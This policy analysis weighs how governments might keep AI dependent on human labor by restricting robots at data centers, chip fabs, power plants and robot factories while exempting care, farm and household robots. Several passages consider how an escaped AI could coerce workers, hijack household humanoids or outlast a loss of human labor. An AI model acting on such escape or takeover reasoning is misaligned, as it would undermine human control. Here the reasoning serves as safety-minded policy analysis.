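The share is much higher where data centers cluster. In 2025, data centers bought 28% of the electricity that Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest electricity seller, sold in the state, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use to about 23%* (2026). Homes and other businesses bought the remaining 72%. If AI used a third of the data centers' share, as in the worldwide figures, it used about 9% of what Dominion sold in Virginia. Nobody can check that estimate precisely, because the federal government doesn't yet track how much electricity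 data centers use.

A government couldn't keep an AI dependent on power workers with a rule that restricts robots only at the plants that sell to data centers, because all the generators on a grid feed the same network. A technology company may sign a contract with a particular nuclear plant, but the contract only governs payment. If that plant shuts down for repairs, other plants increase their output and the data center keeps running. The rule would have to cover so much of the grid that the remaining plants could not supply the data centers. It would then also cover plants that supply hospitals and care homes.

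A power plant that a data center builds for itself is the exception. E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites a study by the research firm Cleanview that found a third of planned US data centers would have power "behind the meter," on their own side of the connection to the grid. Most of that power would come from gas. A government could list such a plant together with the data center, and few other customers would be affected.

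It is uncertain how many of these plants companies will build. Construction or land clearing has begun on only about a fifth of the American gas projects that the IEA tracks, gas turbines are in short supply, and companies still prefer grid power for most data centers. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030. It also calculates that a reliable on-site plant needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the data center uses. This spare capacity is a drawback for a targeted restraint, because a plant with spare turbines can lose one and keep running for some time before it needs a repair crew.

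### Robot factories

Restricting automation in robot factories conflicts with exempting care robots. These factories sell very little to the AI supply chain so far, and most industrial robots go to makers of cars, electronics and metal goods. The reason to list them is that a factory that built general-purpose humanoids without human workers could supply robots to do the work at every other site on the list. But the same factories make the humanoids that care homes might buy, and keeping their production labor-intensive would make these exempt robots more expensive.

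Invented numbers can illustrate how much restraining factory automation might add to the cost of a care robot. Suppose a care humanoid costs $30,000 to make, and assembly labor is 15% of that, or $4,500. An automated factory that eliminated 80% of this labor would save $3,600 per robot, ignoring the cost of the new machinery. Each robot would then cost $26,400 to make, and one from a restrained factory would cost about 14% more. Over a five-year working life, the difference is about $2 a day.

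Most care homes could probably accept that extra cost. The difference would grow if the restraint also covered the suppliers of motors, gears and other parts. If labor made up 20% of the remaining $25,500 and automation could again remove 80% of that labor, the total saving would rise to $7,680, and the restrained robot would cost about 34% more than the automated one. Falling prices for parts would have a similar effect. If the parts cost only $10,000 and assembly still took $4,500 of labor, the restrained robot would cost about a third more even if the restraint covered no suppliers.

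Labor could also limit how many robots a factory can make, though it would constrain production little at first. If each humanoid takes 40 hours to assemble, making 100,000 a year would require roughly 2,200 workers, and electronics companies already run much larger factories. Making ten million a year would require about 220,000 workers, and the aging countries that most want care robots might struggle to find them.

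A government could try to avoid the conflict by exempting factories that make care robots. For general-purpose humanoids, this would undermine the restraint, because an automated plant that builds them for nursing homes could also build them for fabs. The exemption makes more sense for factories that make only special-purpose robots, such as vacuum cleaners or milking machines, which would be little use for running a fab. For humanoids, a subsidy would be safer. Covering the extra cost of 100,000 care robots, at $3,600 each, would take $360 million a year. Taxpayers would bear that cost, and care homes would pay the same price as they would without the restraint.

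### Which sites separate most cleanly

The table ranks the four kinds of site from easiest to hardest to separate.

| Rank | Site | Part that serves AI | Who else a rule would affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data centers | About a third of electricity in 2025, about half by 2030 | Other users of AI chips, and ordinary computing in mixed halls |
| 2 | Chip fabs | Most advanced packaging and nearly all high-bandwidth memory; just under 60% of 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 | Makers of phones, PCs and cars |
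| 3 | Robot factories | Very little so far | Buyers of care, farm and household robots |
| 4 | Power plants | All or nearly all of an on-site plant's output, but only a few percent of US grid power | Everyone connected to the grid |

The order of the last two is debatable. Robot factories serve AI even less than power plants do, and a rule for them would raise prices for the buyers the proposal wants to spare. They rank higher because a government can identify and compensate those buyers, which it could hardly do for every customer on the grid. If ranked separately, an on-site power plant would be beside the data center it serves.

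### Upstream suppliers and choke points

The ranking covers only the sites, and each site depends on suppliers that are even harder to separate. Air separation plants liquefy air and split it into its parts, including nitrogen for fabs and oxygen for hospitals and steelworks. Fabs also use helium, as do the magnets in hospital MRI scanners. Copper mines supply almost every industry. The bearings and small motors in a humanoid's joints are closely related to those in tractors, washing machines and electric wheelchairs.

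Electrical equipment is also hard to separate from the rest of the economy. The IEA says that growing demand from data centers will test the supply of transformers and power electronics, some of which rely on critical inputs from a few producers, notably in China. But utilities also need transformers to replace old ones and connect new homes. A restraint that followed the supply chain all the way up would cover much of mining and heavy industry, so it would no longer be targeted.

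The alternative is to list only a few choke points, the links that AI needs and only a few companies provide. The case for this is strong in theory. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the list would need to add little more than ASML and the three memory makers. Inspectors could visit all the important sites, while farms, mines and most factories could automate as they liked. Self-sufficient AI needs a complete supply chain by definition, so one missing link would be enough to prevent it.

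But choke points can move. Chiam and colleagues note that TSMC has already passed some advanced packaging work to other firms, and that Intel offers a rival method. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that China's dependence on foreign AI chips fell from 90% in 2021 to less than 60% by 2025. Huawei says it has found ways to make nearly state-of-the-art chips without the most advanced machinery. A list that named only TSMC, ASML and the memory makers would leave out China's own supply chain, which is still behind but catching up.

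A short list also leaves everything else open to automation. If mines, power plants and data centers ran without people, the human workforce might shrink to the staff of a few dozen fabs, the kind of small group that Cotra fears an AI could coerce or recruit. Each worker would have more leverage but far fewer colleagues to back them up if they refused to work.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that fab maintenance were the only job still done by people. If everyone died, the AI would lose its supply of new chips but keep the ones it had. Smith and colleagues assume in their forecast that an AI chip stays in service for about five years. During that time, the AI could use its remaining power, data centers and robot factories to learn fab maintenance. Doing this job would protect people only if the AI took longer to learn it than its chips lasted.

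The reason people still do the job therefore matters. A law that requires human technicians stops working once nobody is left to enforce it. If suitable robots already exist and only the law keeps them out of the fab, the AI could bring them in within weeks. If nobody has ever built a robot that can clean and rebuild an etching machine, the AI would have to develop one and then practice on equipment it needs to keep working. A restraint on a choke point protects more when it stops companies from developing the robots at all, including in older fabs that make no AI chips. But this broader restraint requires a longer list of what is restricted and affects more bystanders.

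The links that are easiest to separate from the rest of the economy are also the slowest to hurt an AI when lost. A data center that loses grid power stops once its backup supplies run out, often within days, but one that gets no new chips could keep running for years. The grid is therefore where human workers have the most immediate leverage, but it is also the link that a targeted restraint has the most reason to leave out.

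Restricting robots in one indispensable link would satisfy the definition of dependence but give weak protection in practice. Stronger protection would cover AI data halls and their on-site power plants, advanced chip fabs and their memory and packaging lines, and factories that make general-purpose humanoids. It would leave out the grid, the mines and the makers of ordinary parts. The robot factories have the strongest case for inclusion, since an automated one could supply robots to every link where people still work.

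## How easily does a household humanoid become an industrial one?

A household humanoid would need few changes to do light work in a warehouse or a server hall, and the maker of one well-known model already plans to offer it to industrial firms. The cleanrooms of a chip fab have much stricter requirements. But even a robot that stays in the house can help automate the AI supply chain.

An *exempt robot*, meaning one sold for care, farm or household work, could undermine a targeted restraint in three ways. Its owner could move it to a restricted site (*redeployment*). The skills it learns could improve the software of robots built for fabs and data centers. Large sales of exempt robots could also make industrial ones cheaper and easier to get. The last two are kinds of *spillover*, meaning progress in restricted robots that comes from making, selling and training exempt ones.

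### One robot for homes and warehouses

The clearest example of redeployment, at least as a plan, is NEO, a humanoid that the Norwegian-founded company 1X designed for private homes. It has a light body, a soft surface and no joints that could pinch a finger. Preorders opened in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. 1X said buyers claimed the whole first year's production capacity within five days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*. 1X had a separate industrial robot called Eve and, unlike its competitor Figure, hadn't marketed its home robot to businesses, according to RobotDyn's *Robot Invasion*.

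That changed on December 11, 2025, when 1X announced a partnership with EQT, a Swedish private equity firm that had first invested in it in 2023. The two companies planned to make up to 10,000 humanoids available to EQT's portfolio companies between 2026 and 2030, mainly for logistics, warehousing, manufacturing, facility operations and healthcare. The robot was NEO, and the announcement mentioned no industrial version. NEO's price was still $20,000 before discounts, according to Private Equity Wire's *EQT to deploy 10,000 humanoid robots across portfolio companies*, which summarizes a Bloomberg report.

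Some coverage made the deal sound firmer than it was. eWeek's *1X Plans to Deploy 10,000 Household Robots as Industrial Labor* (2025) reported that 1X had secured a "commitment" to deploy the robots. 1X itself wrote only of a "shared intent" and left each EQT portfolio company to decide whether to use any. EQT coordinates deliveries and has negotiated a discount, but it isn't buying the robots. Nobody has promised to spend the $200 million that all 10,000 would cost at list price.

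The deal matters for a targeted restraint mainly because EQT's portfolio includes more than 70 data centers and 145 clinics. Such a restraint would exempt the clinics but could cover the data centers. 1X didn't name data centers among the intended uses, so there is no sign that it plans to send robots there. But EQT could move a robot from a clinic to a data center.

In 2026 1X opened a factory in Hayward, California, that can make 10,000 NEOs in its first year. The company wants to make more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. EQT's 10,000 robots, spread over five years, would take about 2% of that larger output, so 1X could supply industrial customers without making households wait. The Next Web expects business customers to bring higher margins on the early robots, which would help pay for lowering the home version's price.

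Deliveries are further behind. When the factory opened, its robots went to internal testing. In July, Mielnik (2026) expected NEO to reach American homes in late 2026, with human operators steering it remotely some of the time at first (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). In October, Mchunu (2026) still described it as available for preorder (*1X NEO Review (2026)*). 1X had planned business pilots in the United States for 2026, but it is unclear whether any EQT company has ordered a robot. There is good evidence that a manufacturer considers one machine suitable for both markets, but little so far on how well it does industrial work.

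A NEO that someone steers from an office still depends on human labor. But an AI could steer the robot through the same connection, and recordings of the operator's work can help train the robot to work without an operator.

Industrial robots are also learning household work. Apptronik sells its humanoid Apollo to industry, and the logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 of them in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has used the newer Apollo 2 to put away a watering can (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). An inspector who found an Apollo or a NEO in a shipping crate could not tell from the machine what kind of work it would do.

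### How the hardware compares

NEO's specifications are surprisingly close to those of an industrial humanoid. According to the manufacturer's data, as listed by Mchunu, NEO is 1.68 meters tall, weighs 30 kilograms and walks at 1.4 meters per second. It can carry 25 kilograms, and its battery lasts about four hours. Apptronik gave the same carrying capacity and battery life for the first Apollo in 2023, although that robot weighs about 73 kilograms. Digit, a warehouse humanoid from Agility Robotics, walks about as fast as NEO and carries 16 kilograms. Boston Dynamics' Atlas can lift 50 kilograms.

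These figures probably make NEO look more capable than it is. 1X also gives a maximum lift of 70 kilograms, more than twice the robot's own weight, but a payload of only about 8 kilograms per arm. The per-arm payload matters more for a robot that has to hold a part at arm's length while fitting it into a machine.

NEO's hands look good enough for fine work. According to 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, they have 25 independent movements, including the wrist, compared with 27 in a human hand, and 1X claims they can position themselves to within 0.2 millimeters. Demonstrations show them screwing in light bulbs and picking grapes, but 钟 notes that *Wired* learned engineers had programmed some of the demonstrated movements in advance or controlled them remotely.

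Industrial sites also demand much more endurance than homes. Fabs and data centers run day and night. If NEO needed an hour of charging after every four hours of work, it would work about 19 hours a day on continuous shifts, or 7,000 hours a year. At two hours a day in a home, it would take almost ten years to work that much. Motors, batteries and the cords that pull the fingers might therefore last a decade in a home but only a year in a factory.

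An owner might accept even a robot that wears out after 7,000 hours, if it does the job well. At a price of $20,000, it would cost less than $3 per hour of work, not counting electricity and repairs.

Fabs need cleaner air and tighter control of static electricity than homes do. A cleanroom that meets class 5 of the international standard may contain at most 3,520 particles of half a micrometer or larger per cubic meter of air, whereas ordinary indoor air can contain millions. NEO could add particles as its washable cover sheds fibers and its moving parts rub together. Static is a risk because a person can build up thousands of volts by walking across a carpet, and a discharge of less than 100 volts can damage some electronic parts. Technicians wear grounding straps and special clothing to prevent this, and a robot with a soft plastic body would need similar protection.

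These problems look solvable. People also shed particles and carry static charge, so fabs dress them in suits, and a robot could wear one too. The subfab, below the cleanroom, has looser limits. A fab would still have to test the robot carefully, since one contaminated machine can ruin many wafers, and it might find it simpler to use a robot designed for cleanrooms than to modify a NEO.

A server hall is an easier place to work. Nobody there needs a cleanroom suit, though technicians still have to guard against static. Drives, network cables and optical plugs weigh far less than NEO can hold in one hand. A complete server with eight AI chips can weigh 130 kilograms, which is too heavy for NEO, but technicians also need a mechanical lift to move one. Heat may be a bigger problem, because the air behind the racks can exceed 40°C and the robot's motors have to stay cool. The body of a household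 humanoid is probably good enough for many common data center jobs, if its software can do the work.

### How one model learns many tasks and bodies

A robot foundation model can bring a skill into a factory without anyone transferring a robot. Training typically starts with a model that has already learned from internet data to connect images with text. Engineers then train it on recordings of robots at work, many made while people steered the robots. Each example combines camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink," the robot's joint positions, and its next movements.

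In the simplest version, training adjusts the model's settings θ to make the recorded movements as probable as possible. It maximizes the sum of log p_θ(*a* | *o*, *s*, *l*) over all the examples, where *a* stands for the movements, *o* for the images, *s* for the joint positions and *l* for the instruction. The formula is the same for dishwasher and conveyor belt tasks, so engineers can put examples of both in one training set.

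Different bodies are harder to combine in one model because the model outputs each movement as a list of numbers, and the length of the list depends on the robot. A pair of simple arms with grippers might need 14 numbers at each step, while a humanoid with complete hands might need more than 50. Developers can pad the shorter lists with zeros, or give each body its own small input and output layers and share the rest of the model. The shared part can learn things that are true for every robot, such as where to hold a mug or how a cable bends.

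Google DeepMind has published some of the best evidence that skills carry over from one robot body to another. In 2025 it reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could do tasks on the Apollo humanoid and on a pair of Franka arms, even though its training data showed those tasks only on a different pair of arms. In 2026 it used a single saved version of Gemini Robotics 2 to control an Apollo 2 with two types of hand and two Franka arms with a gripper, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Parada reports that a smaller version can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

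If each example took two minutes, one operator could record all 200 in a working day. But those examples are for adapting a model to a new body, and learning a difficult new job, such as rebuilding an etching machine, could take far more. A targeted restraint that limited only the number of robots at a site might still let a company record enough examples to adapt a model it had trained elsewhere.

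### Do household skills help in a factory?

Google DeepMind's newest robot model already works in both household and industrial settings. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it in November. The model can fold clothes, hand out snacks and sort car parts. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, it controlled the arms and hands of an Apollo 2 robot that moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed. A second model tracked the overall job. Google argued that automating this work could give technicians more time for complex assembly, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

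The Mercedes robot succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google didn't disclose how many attempts the robot made or whether it kept pace with the production line. Laboratory results were more uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates rose from an earlier model's 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

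A model can do both kinds of work even if practice at one didn't help with the other. Google may have collected plenty of data for each. Figure reported in August 2025 that the model design its robots used to sort packages could also fold laundry after training on new data. Reusing the design saved engineering work, but Figure didn't measure whether sorting packages had made the robot better at laundry.

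Physical Intelligence came closer to measuring transfer in its 2025 experiments with π0.5. It trained versions of the model with some of the data left out and tested them on household tasks. Versions trained without recordings from other kinds of robot, such as fixed arms in a laboratory, did markedly worse, so experience on other machines can help a household robot. Whether experience in homes helps a factory robot is the question that matters for a targeted restraint, and no published experiment seems to have tested it directly.

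Researchers could test this fairly easily by training two copies of a model, only one of them with household recordings, then giving both the same examples from a fab and comparing the results. If the copy trained with household recordings needed 200 fab examples to reach a certain success rate and the other needed 1,000, the household recordings would have reduced the number of fab examples needed by four-fifths. If both needed about 1,000, this kind of spillover would matter much less.

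Training robots in homes may prepare them especially well for the work that AI still depends on people to do. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task ten times in new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including all ten at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. The models did much worse at the housework. Across all of them, only 5 of 90 attempts ended with a dish in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

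The test was a simulation with only one task of each kind, so it can't establish that housework is generally harder than factory work. But the pattern makes sense, because a conveyor presents similar parts in a similar way, while laundry takes a different shape each time. Maintenance in fabs and data centers is also irregular, so a company that solved household chores would have solved some of the same problems, such as handling soft objects, working in clutter and recovering from mistakes.

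General-purpose language models may also make it easier to change a robot's job. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) used GPT Astra to direct a real Unitree G1 in an unfamiliar kitchen. The model chose from a library of ready-made skills, including walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and used stored images to remember where things were. The robot cleared away cartons and fetched medicine without training on that kitchen. The same model could plan work in a server hall if somebody supplied skills for handling cables and drives.

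How much the exemption improves industrial robots depends on where their abilities come from. 1X (2026) announced in January that NEO's new model learns first from internet video and then from robot data. If video and general language models provide most of what a robot needs, industrial robots will improve quickly even if nobody sells a household humanoid. The exemption would then do little extra harm, but the restraint would also do less to limit what robots can do.

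If robots learn mostly from their own experience, household sales matter because every robot sold can record training data. Physical Intelligence trained π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on roughly 10,000 hours of robot recordings. If 1X sold 10,000 NEOs and each worked two hours a day, they could record twice that much every day. Much of it would be repetitive, and owners might refuse to share video from their homes. Still, 钟 describes getting into homes early to collect data as part of 1X's strategy.

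### How household sales could make industrial robots cheaper

Household and industrial humanoids use similar motors, gears, batteries and sensors, so selling more of one can lower the cost of the other. A *learning curve* describes this effect. It assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative output, the total number ever made, doubles. If a robot costs C₀ after N₀ units and the cost falls by a fraction *r* with each doubling, the cost after N units is:

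C(N) = C₀ × (1 − *r*)^log₂(N/N₀)

Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Going from 20,000 to 1.28 million takes six doublings. If each doubling lowers the cost by 20%, a robot that cost $20,000 to make would then cost about $5,200 (0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the original).

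The 20% is an assumption. Solar panel prices have fallen by somewhat more than that with each doubling, and lithium-ion battery prices by somewhat less. There seems to be no reliable measured rate for humanoids, which companies have made in quantity for only a short time, or for actuators, the motor units that move their joints. The choice of rate makes a big difference, since six doublings would reduce the cost to 53% of the original at 10% per doubling and to 12% at 30%.

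Only part of this decline would come from exempt robots. Suppose 80% of the additional 1.26 million robots go to homes, farms and care providers. Without those sales, cumulative output would reach 272,000, and the cost would fall to 43% of the original, or about $8,600. By this estimate, exempt sales would make each industrial robot about $3,400, or nearly 40%, cheaper.

That might not change many decisions at a fab. A skilled technician in a rich country costs an employer more than $8,600 within a few months, so a robot that could replace one would be a bargain at either price. Some industrial buyers will pay far more. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, or $300,000 each, although the order comes from a related party, may include services and won't start shipping until 2027. Companies like these care much more about what a robot can do than about whether it costs $5,000 or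 $9,000.

Household production could matter more because of how many robots it makes available. If 1X reached 100,000 robots a year, it could redirect more than 8,000 a month to other customers. Without household sales, somebody would first have to build the factories and train their workers. A government that relied on a shortage of robots to slow automation would lose that protection as household production grew.

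An AI that had escaped human control could also use the robots already in homes if it managed to hijack them. For now there are too few to matter. Even if all 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 could do a technician's job, they would replace at most 0.2% of the tens of millions of workers that Cotra thinks AI still needs. Zhou believes that only a few thousand are working, and that customers bought most of the rest for entertainment. Millions of capable household humanoids could replace a much larger share of those workers, and a legal ban on redeployment would not stop an AI that had already defied its operators.

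### Why humanoids may take longer than their makers expect

Humanoids have done very little for paying customers so far. Agility has the longest commercial record of any humanoid maker, but in the first half of 2026 it sold no robots and its total revenue was $174,362. Nexithon Technologies counts nine facilities that have committed to using Agility's robots, but Agility's flagship customer has only three machines. If a company that specializes in industrial humanoids has got only this far, a home robot is unlikely to take over the work in a data center soon.

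Success rates that look high in a demonstration can be too low for a workplace. Suppose Google's 96% applies to single brackets and the robot picks 500 in an eight-hour shift. It would fail 20 times, or once every 24 minutes, and somebody would have to be nearby to deal with each failure. 智东西 quotes a reader who made the same objection, that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line. Mistakes would be more expensive in a fab, where a dropped part could damage a machine worth millions of dollars.

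Robots also break down. If a robot working 7,000 hours a year needed a repair every 500 hours, a fleet of 1,000 would need 14,000 repairs a year, or about 38 a day. Robot makers don't usually publish the figures needed to check the 500-hour guess. But until robots can repair each other, fleets will need human technicians, as Lee has long argued.

Fine manipulation remains a weakness as well. Google's own figures for Gemini Robotics 2 show that robots are still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October 2026 simulation in which four leading language models beat a specialized robot model at following instructions and understanding space, but all did worse than it at manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a model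 recognized a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles.

These problems are strong reasons to doubt that household humanoids will staff fabs in 2027, but they may not last. Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 less than four months after Gemini Robotics 2, and reported success rates 30 to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. A government that waited until robots were reliable enough for a fab would have little time to act before companies began installing them.

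Companies also require more reliability from robots than an AI would need to keep going without people. A company will hire a technician instead if a robot is slow or drops one part in 25. An AI with no technicians left could tolerate slow, wasteful robots as long as they repaired its equipment faster than it failed. Robots could therefore bring an industry to what Cotra calls adequacy before companies wanted to buy them.

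### What a ban on redeployment would miss

A ban on redeployment could keep a clinic's NEO from being used in a data center, if regulators could enforce it with software locks or inspections. It would not stop 1X from using recordings from the clinic to train industrial robots, or stop its suppliers from using the extra production to cut the price of motors for those robots.

Skills that spread from household robots to industrial ones are harder to deal with than hardware that does. A rich company can buy expensive robots, but it can't buy one that rebuilds etching machines if nobody knows how to make it. Although regulators can count the robots leaving a factory, a company can copy a trained model to another robot at almost no cost. Keeping household data out of industrial models would require a separate rule about training, but developers often mix data from many sources before they know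 what a model will do.

Household work such as folding laundry might help a robot learn to handle soft and irregular objects, but it won't teach the robot to judge the residue on a chamber wall or fit a vacuum seal without a leak. Robots would probably need to practice those tasks on real chipmaking machines, and chipmakers and their equipment suppliers control most of those. A targeted restraint could therefore keep robots from getting this practice, even if millions of humanoids were working in homes.

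## Do care, farm and household work need general-purpose robots?

Farms could do without general-purpose robots fairly easily, and so could care homes for now. Households would give up more, because special-purpose robots clean floors and cut grass but do few other chores.

A targeted restraint could therefore exempt only special-purpose robots, in line with RAND's advice to restrict specialized machines less. A robotic lawn mower can't replace failed servers, so most of the redeployment problem would disappear. Spillover would also shrink, because humanoid makers would lose the sales and training data they hope to get from homes.

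Special-purpose robots dominate sales. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, puts 2025 sales at 34.2 million consumer robots and about 7,000 full-size humanoids.

| Type of robot | Units sold worldwide | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer robots, mostly for domestic tasks | 34.2 million | 2025 |
| Professional service robots, all types | Almost 250,000 | 2025 |
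| Transport and logistics robots (included in the row above) | 117,500 | 2025 |
| Farm robots | About 19,500 | 2024 |
| Full-size humanoids for commercial and professional work | About 7,000 | 2025 |
| Robots for care at home | 536 | 2024 |

The 2024 figures come from IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025). They can be used to compare the sizes of these markets but not to measure growth, because a different set of companies reports each year. For example, IFR reports that consumer robot sales grew 37% in 2025, which implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, but its previous report gave 20.1 million. The humanoid figure is lower than Zhou's estimate of 20,000 partly because it excludes robots under 140 centimeters tall and those for research or entertainment.

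### Farms

Milking robots are the most established farm robots. A cow walks into a stall when she chooses, usually because there is feed inside. The robot reads her tag, cleans her teats, locates them with a laser or camera, and attaches the milking cups. One machine can milk about 60 cows. These robots have been on sale since the 1990s, and they now milk more than half of Norway's cows, but only a few percent of American dairy farms have one.

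Weeding robots are much less common, and they use several methods. Hudson Institute's *Embodied AI* describes Aigen's Element, which finds and removes weeds by itself and coordinates with other Elements in the field. The Danish company FarmDroid makes a robot that records where it sows each seed and later hoes everywhere else, so it doesn't need to tell a crop from a weed. Carbon Robotics sells a tractor-pulled machine that burns weeds with lasers. All three appeal mostly to growers who would otherwise pay people to weed by hand, such as organic vegetable farmers.

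How well machines can harvest varies more by crop. Combine harvesters already do nearly all the work for grain, but fruit is difficult because a robot has to find ripe fruit behind leaves and pick it without bruising it. A 2014 review of 50 fruit and vegetable harvesting robots found that they picked 66% of their targets on average and took 33 seconds for each. Newer machines are faster, but few growers rely on them. Abundant Robotics, which built an apple picker that worked by suction, shut down in 2021.

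Farm robot sales fell 6% in 2024, mainly because farmers bought fewer robots for cultivation and milking, according to IFR's *service robots see global growth boom*.

A humanoid wouldn't solve the main problems of fruit picking, which are finding fruit behind leaves and gripping it gently. It would also have only two arms, while a purpose-built picker can have several and roll along the row on wheels. Humanoids would make more sense for irregular jobs, such as mending a fence, clearing a blocked machine or helping a cow give birth. No special-purpose robot does all of these jobs, but humanoids don't do them yet either.

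### Care homes

Japan has subsidized care robots for more than a decade, but the most widely used device there is a bed sensor with no moving parts, which alerts staff when a resident wakes up or gets out of bed. In a survey of 8,955 care providers in October 2025, 66.7% of residential homes used bed sensors every day, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Japon : maisons de retraite, le capteur plutôt que le robot* (2026). Only 9.1% used robotic aids for transfers, such as moving a resident from bed to wheelchair. Across all types of care provider, 1.0% used conversation robots daily.

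Transfer aids are rare even though the government reimburses up to ¥1 million for a robot that helps with transfers or bathing, compared with ¥300,000 for other devices. Some transfer aids support a seated person's chest and tilt them forward onto their feet. Others are powered suits that take strain off a care worker's back.

The anthropologist James Wright saw one reason for the slow adoption during fieldwork in a Japanese care home (*Robots Won't Save Japan*, 2023). Staff tried a transfer robot called Hug and gave it up within days because wheeling it from room to room took too much time and it could lift only a few of the residents comfortably.

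A humanoid could walk to the next room by itself. But lifting a frail adult takes a lot of strength and is dangerous if anything goes wrong, and NEO can carry only 25 kilograms. In 2015, the Japanese research institute RIKEN built Robear, a two-armed robot for this job, which weighed 140 kilograms and never went on sale. Many homes instead use a ceiling hoist, a much simpler machine that can't fall over and that lifts the resident in a sling and moves along a rail.

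Mobility aids are also simple compared with a humanoid. A robotic walker has motors that help its user uphill and brakes that slow it downhill. It supports someone who can still walk, so it can replace some of a care worker's help.

There is some good evidence on how such devices affect staff. The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied about 860 Japanese nursing homes in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021). Homes that buy robots may be better run to begin with, so the economists used differences in subsidies between prefectures to isolate the robots' effect. Robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. In later work, the same economists found that employment and retention were most strongly linked to monitoring robots, which are among the simplest.

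The evidence for residents is more mixed. A trial published in 2017 by the nursing researcher Wendy Moyle and colleagues assigned 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes to one of three treatments for ten weeks. Some spent 15 minutes three times a week with Paro, a robotic seal that moves and makes sounds when people touch it. Others got the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the rest got their usual care. Residents with the working seal talked to it and looked at it more than those with the switched-off one did. In video recordings, they also showed more pleasure and less agitation than residents who got usual care, but a standard questionnaire found no difference in agitation between the groups. Much of the benefit may have come from having something soft to hold.

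Bed sensors seem to help residents too, though the evidence is weaker. Sankei Shimbun reported in *介護現場の人手不足を補う「ヒト型助手ロボット」* (2026) that care homes with one company's sensors had halved staff visits to residents' rooms and had 20% fewer falls. The article mentions no comparison group, so other changes at these homes might explain part of the improvement.

Many care providers still have no robots. In a 2025 survey by Fukuoka Prefecture, 58.2% of the 1,386 providers that responded had not introduced any care robots, and another 14.3% were only considering it. Only 17% of the providers contacted responded, and those interested in robots may have been more likely to do so. Most care providers could therefore gain a lot from existing special-purpose devices before they needed a humanoid.

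### Homes

Household robots mostly clean floors and mow lawns. A robot vacuum maps the rooms, plans a route around the furniture and returns to its dock to charge. Many models can also mop, and some wash their own mops. A robot mower uses a buried wire or satellite signals to stay on the lawn. Machines for domestic tasks made up 97% of the consumer robots sold in 2024.

Washing machines and dishwashers have long done much of the other housework. People still pick clothes up off the floor, put them in the washer, move them to the dryer, fold them and put them away. They also clear the table, make beds, wipe counters and clean the bathroom. These chores involve many different objects and places, which makes it hard to build a separate machine for each.

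Companies have tried to build single-purpose machines for household work, most notably for folding laundry. The Japanese startup Seven Dreamers developed Laundroid, a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator that took several minutes to fold a T-shirt. The company went bankrupt in 2019. FoldiMate, an American company, developed a simpler machine, but someone had to clip in each item by hand, and it couldn't fold everything in a normal load. FoldiMate closed about two years after Seven Dreamers went bankrupt.

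Special-purpose robots are gradually gaining abilities. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling a vacuum with a small arm that can pick up socks and other light objects from the floor but can't make a bed. A narrow exemption would probably cover this vacuum, since its arm is too weak and too close to the floor for most work in a data center.

### One machine or many

A general-purpose robot has the biggest advantage when there are many short tasks. Suppose a machine for one short chore costs $1,500 and a humanoid that can do all such chores costs $20,000. The humanoid would be cheaper if a household had at least 14 of these chores. Using separate machines would also require space to store all 14, which in a small apartment could be a bigger obstacle than the price.

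For long, regular tasks, a special-purpose robot is far cheaper than a humanoid. A $500 vacuum that runs for an hour a day and lasts five years costs about 27 cents per hour of work, while a humanoid that worked two hours a day over the same period would cost about $5.50 an hour. But a $1,500 machine that ran for only ten minutes a day would cost about $5 an hour, nearly as much as the humanoid. These figures leave out electricity and repairs.

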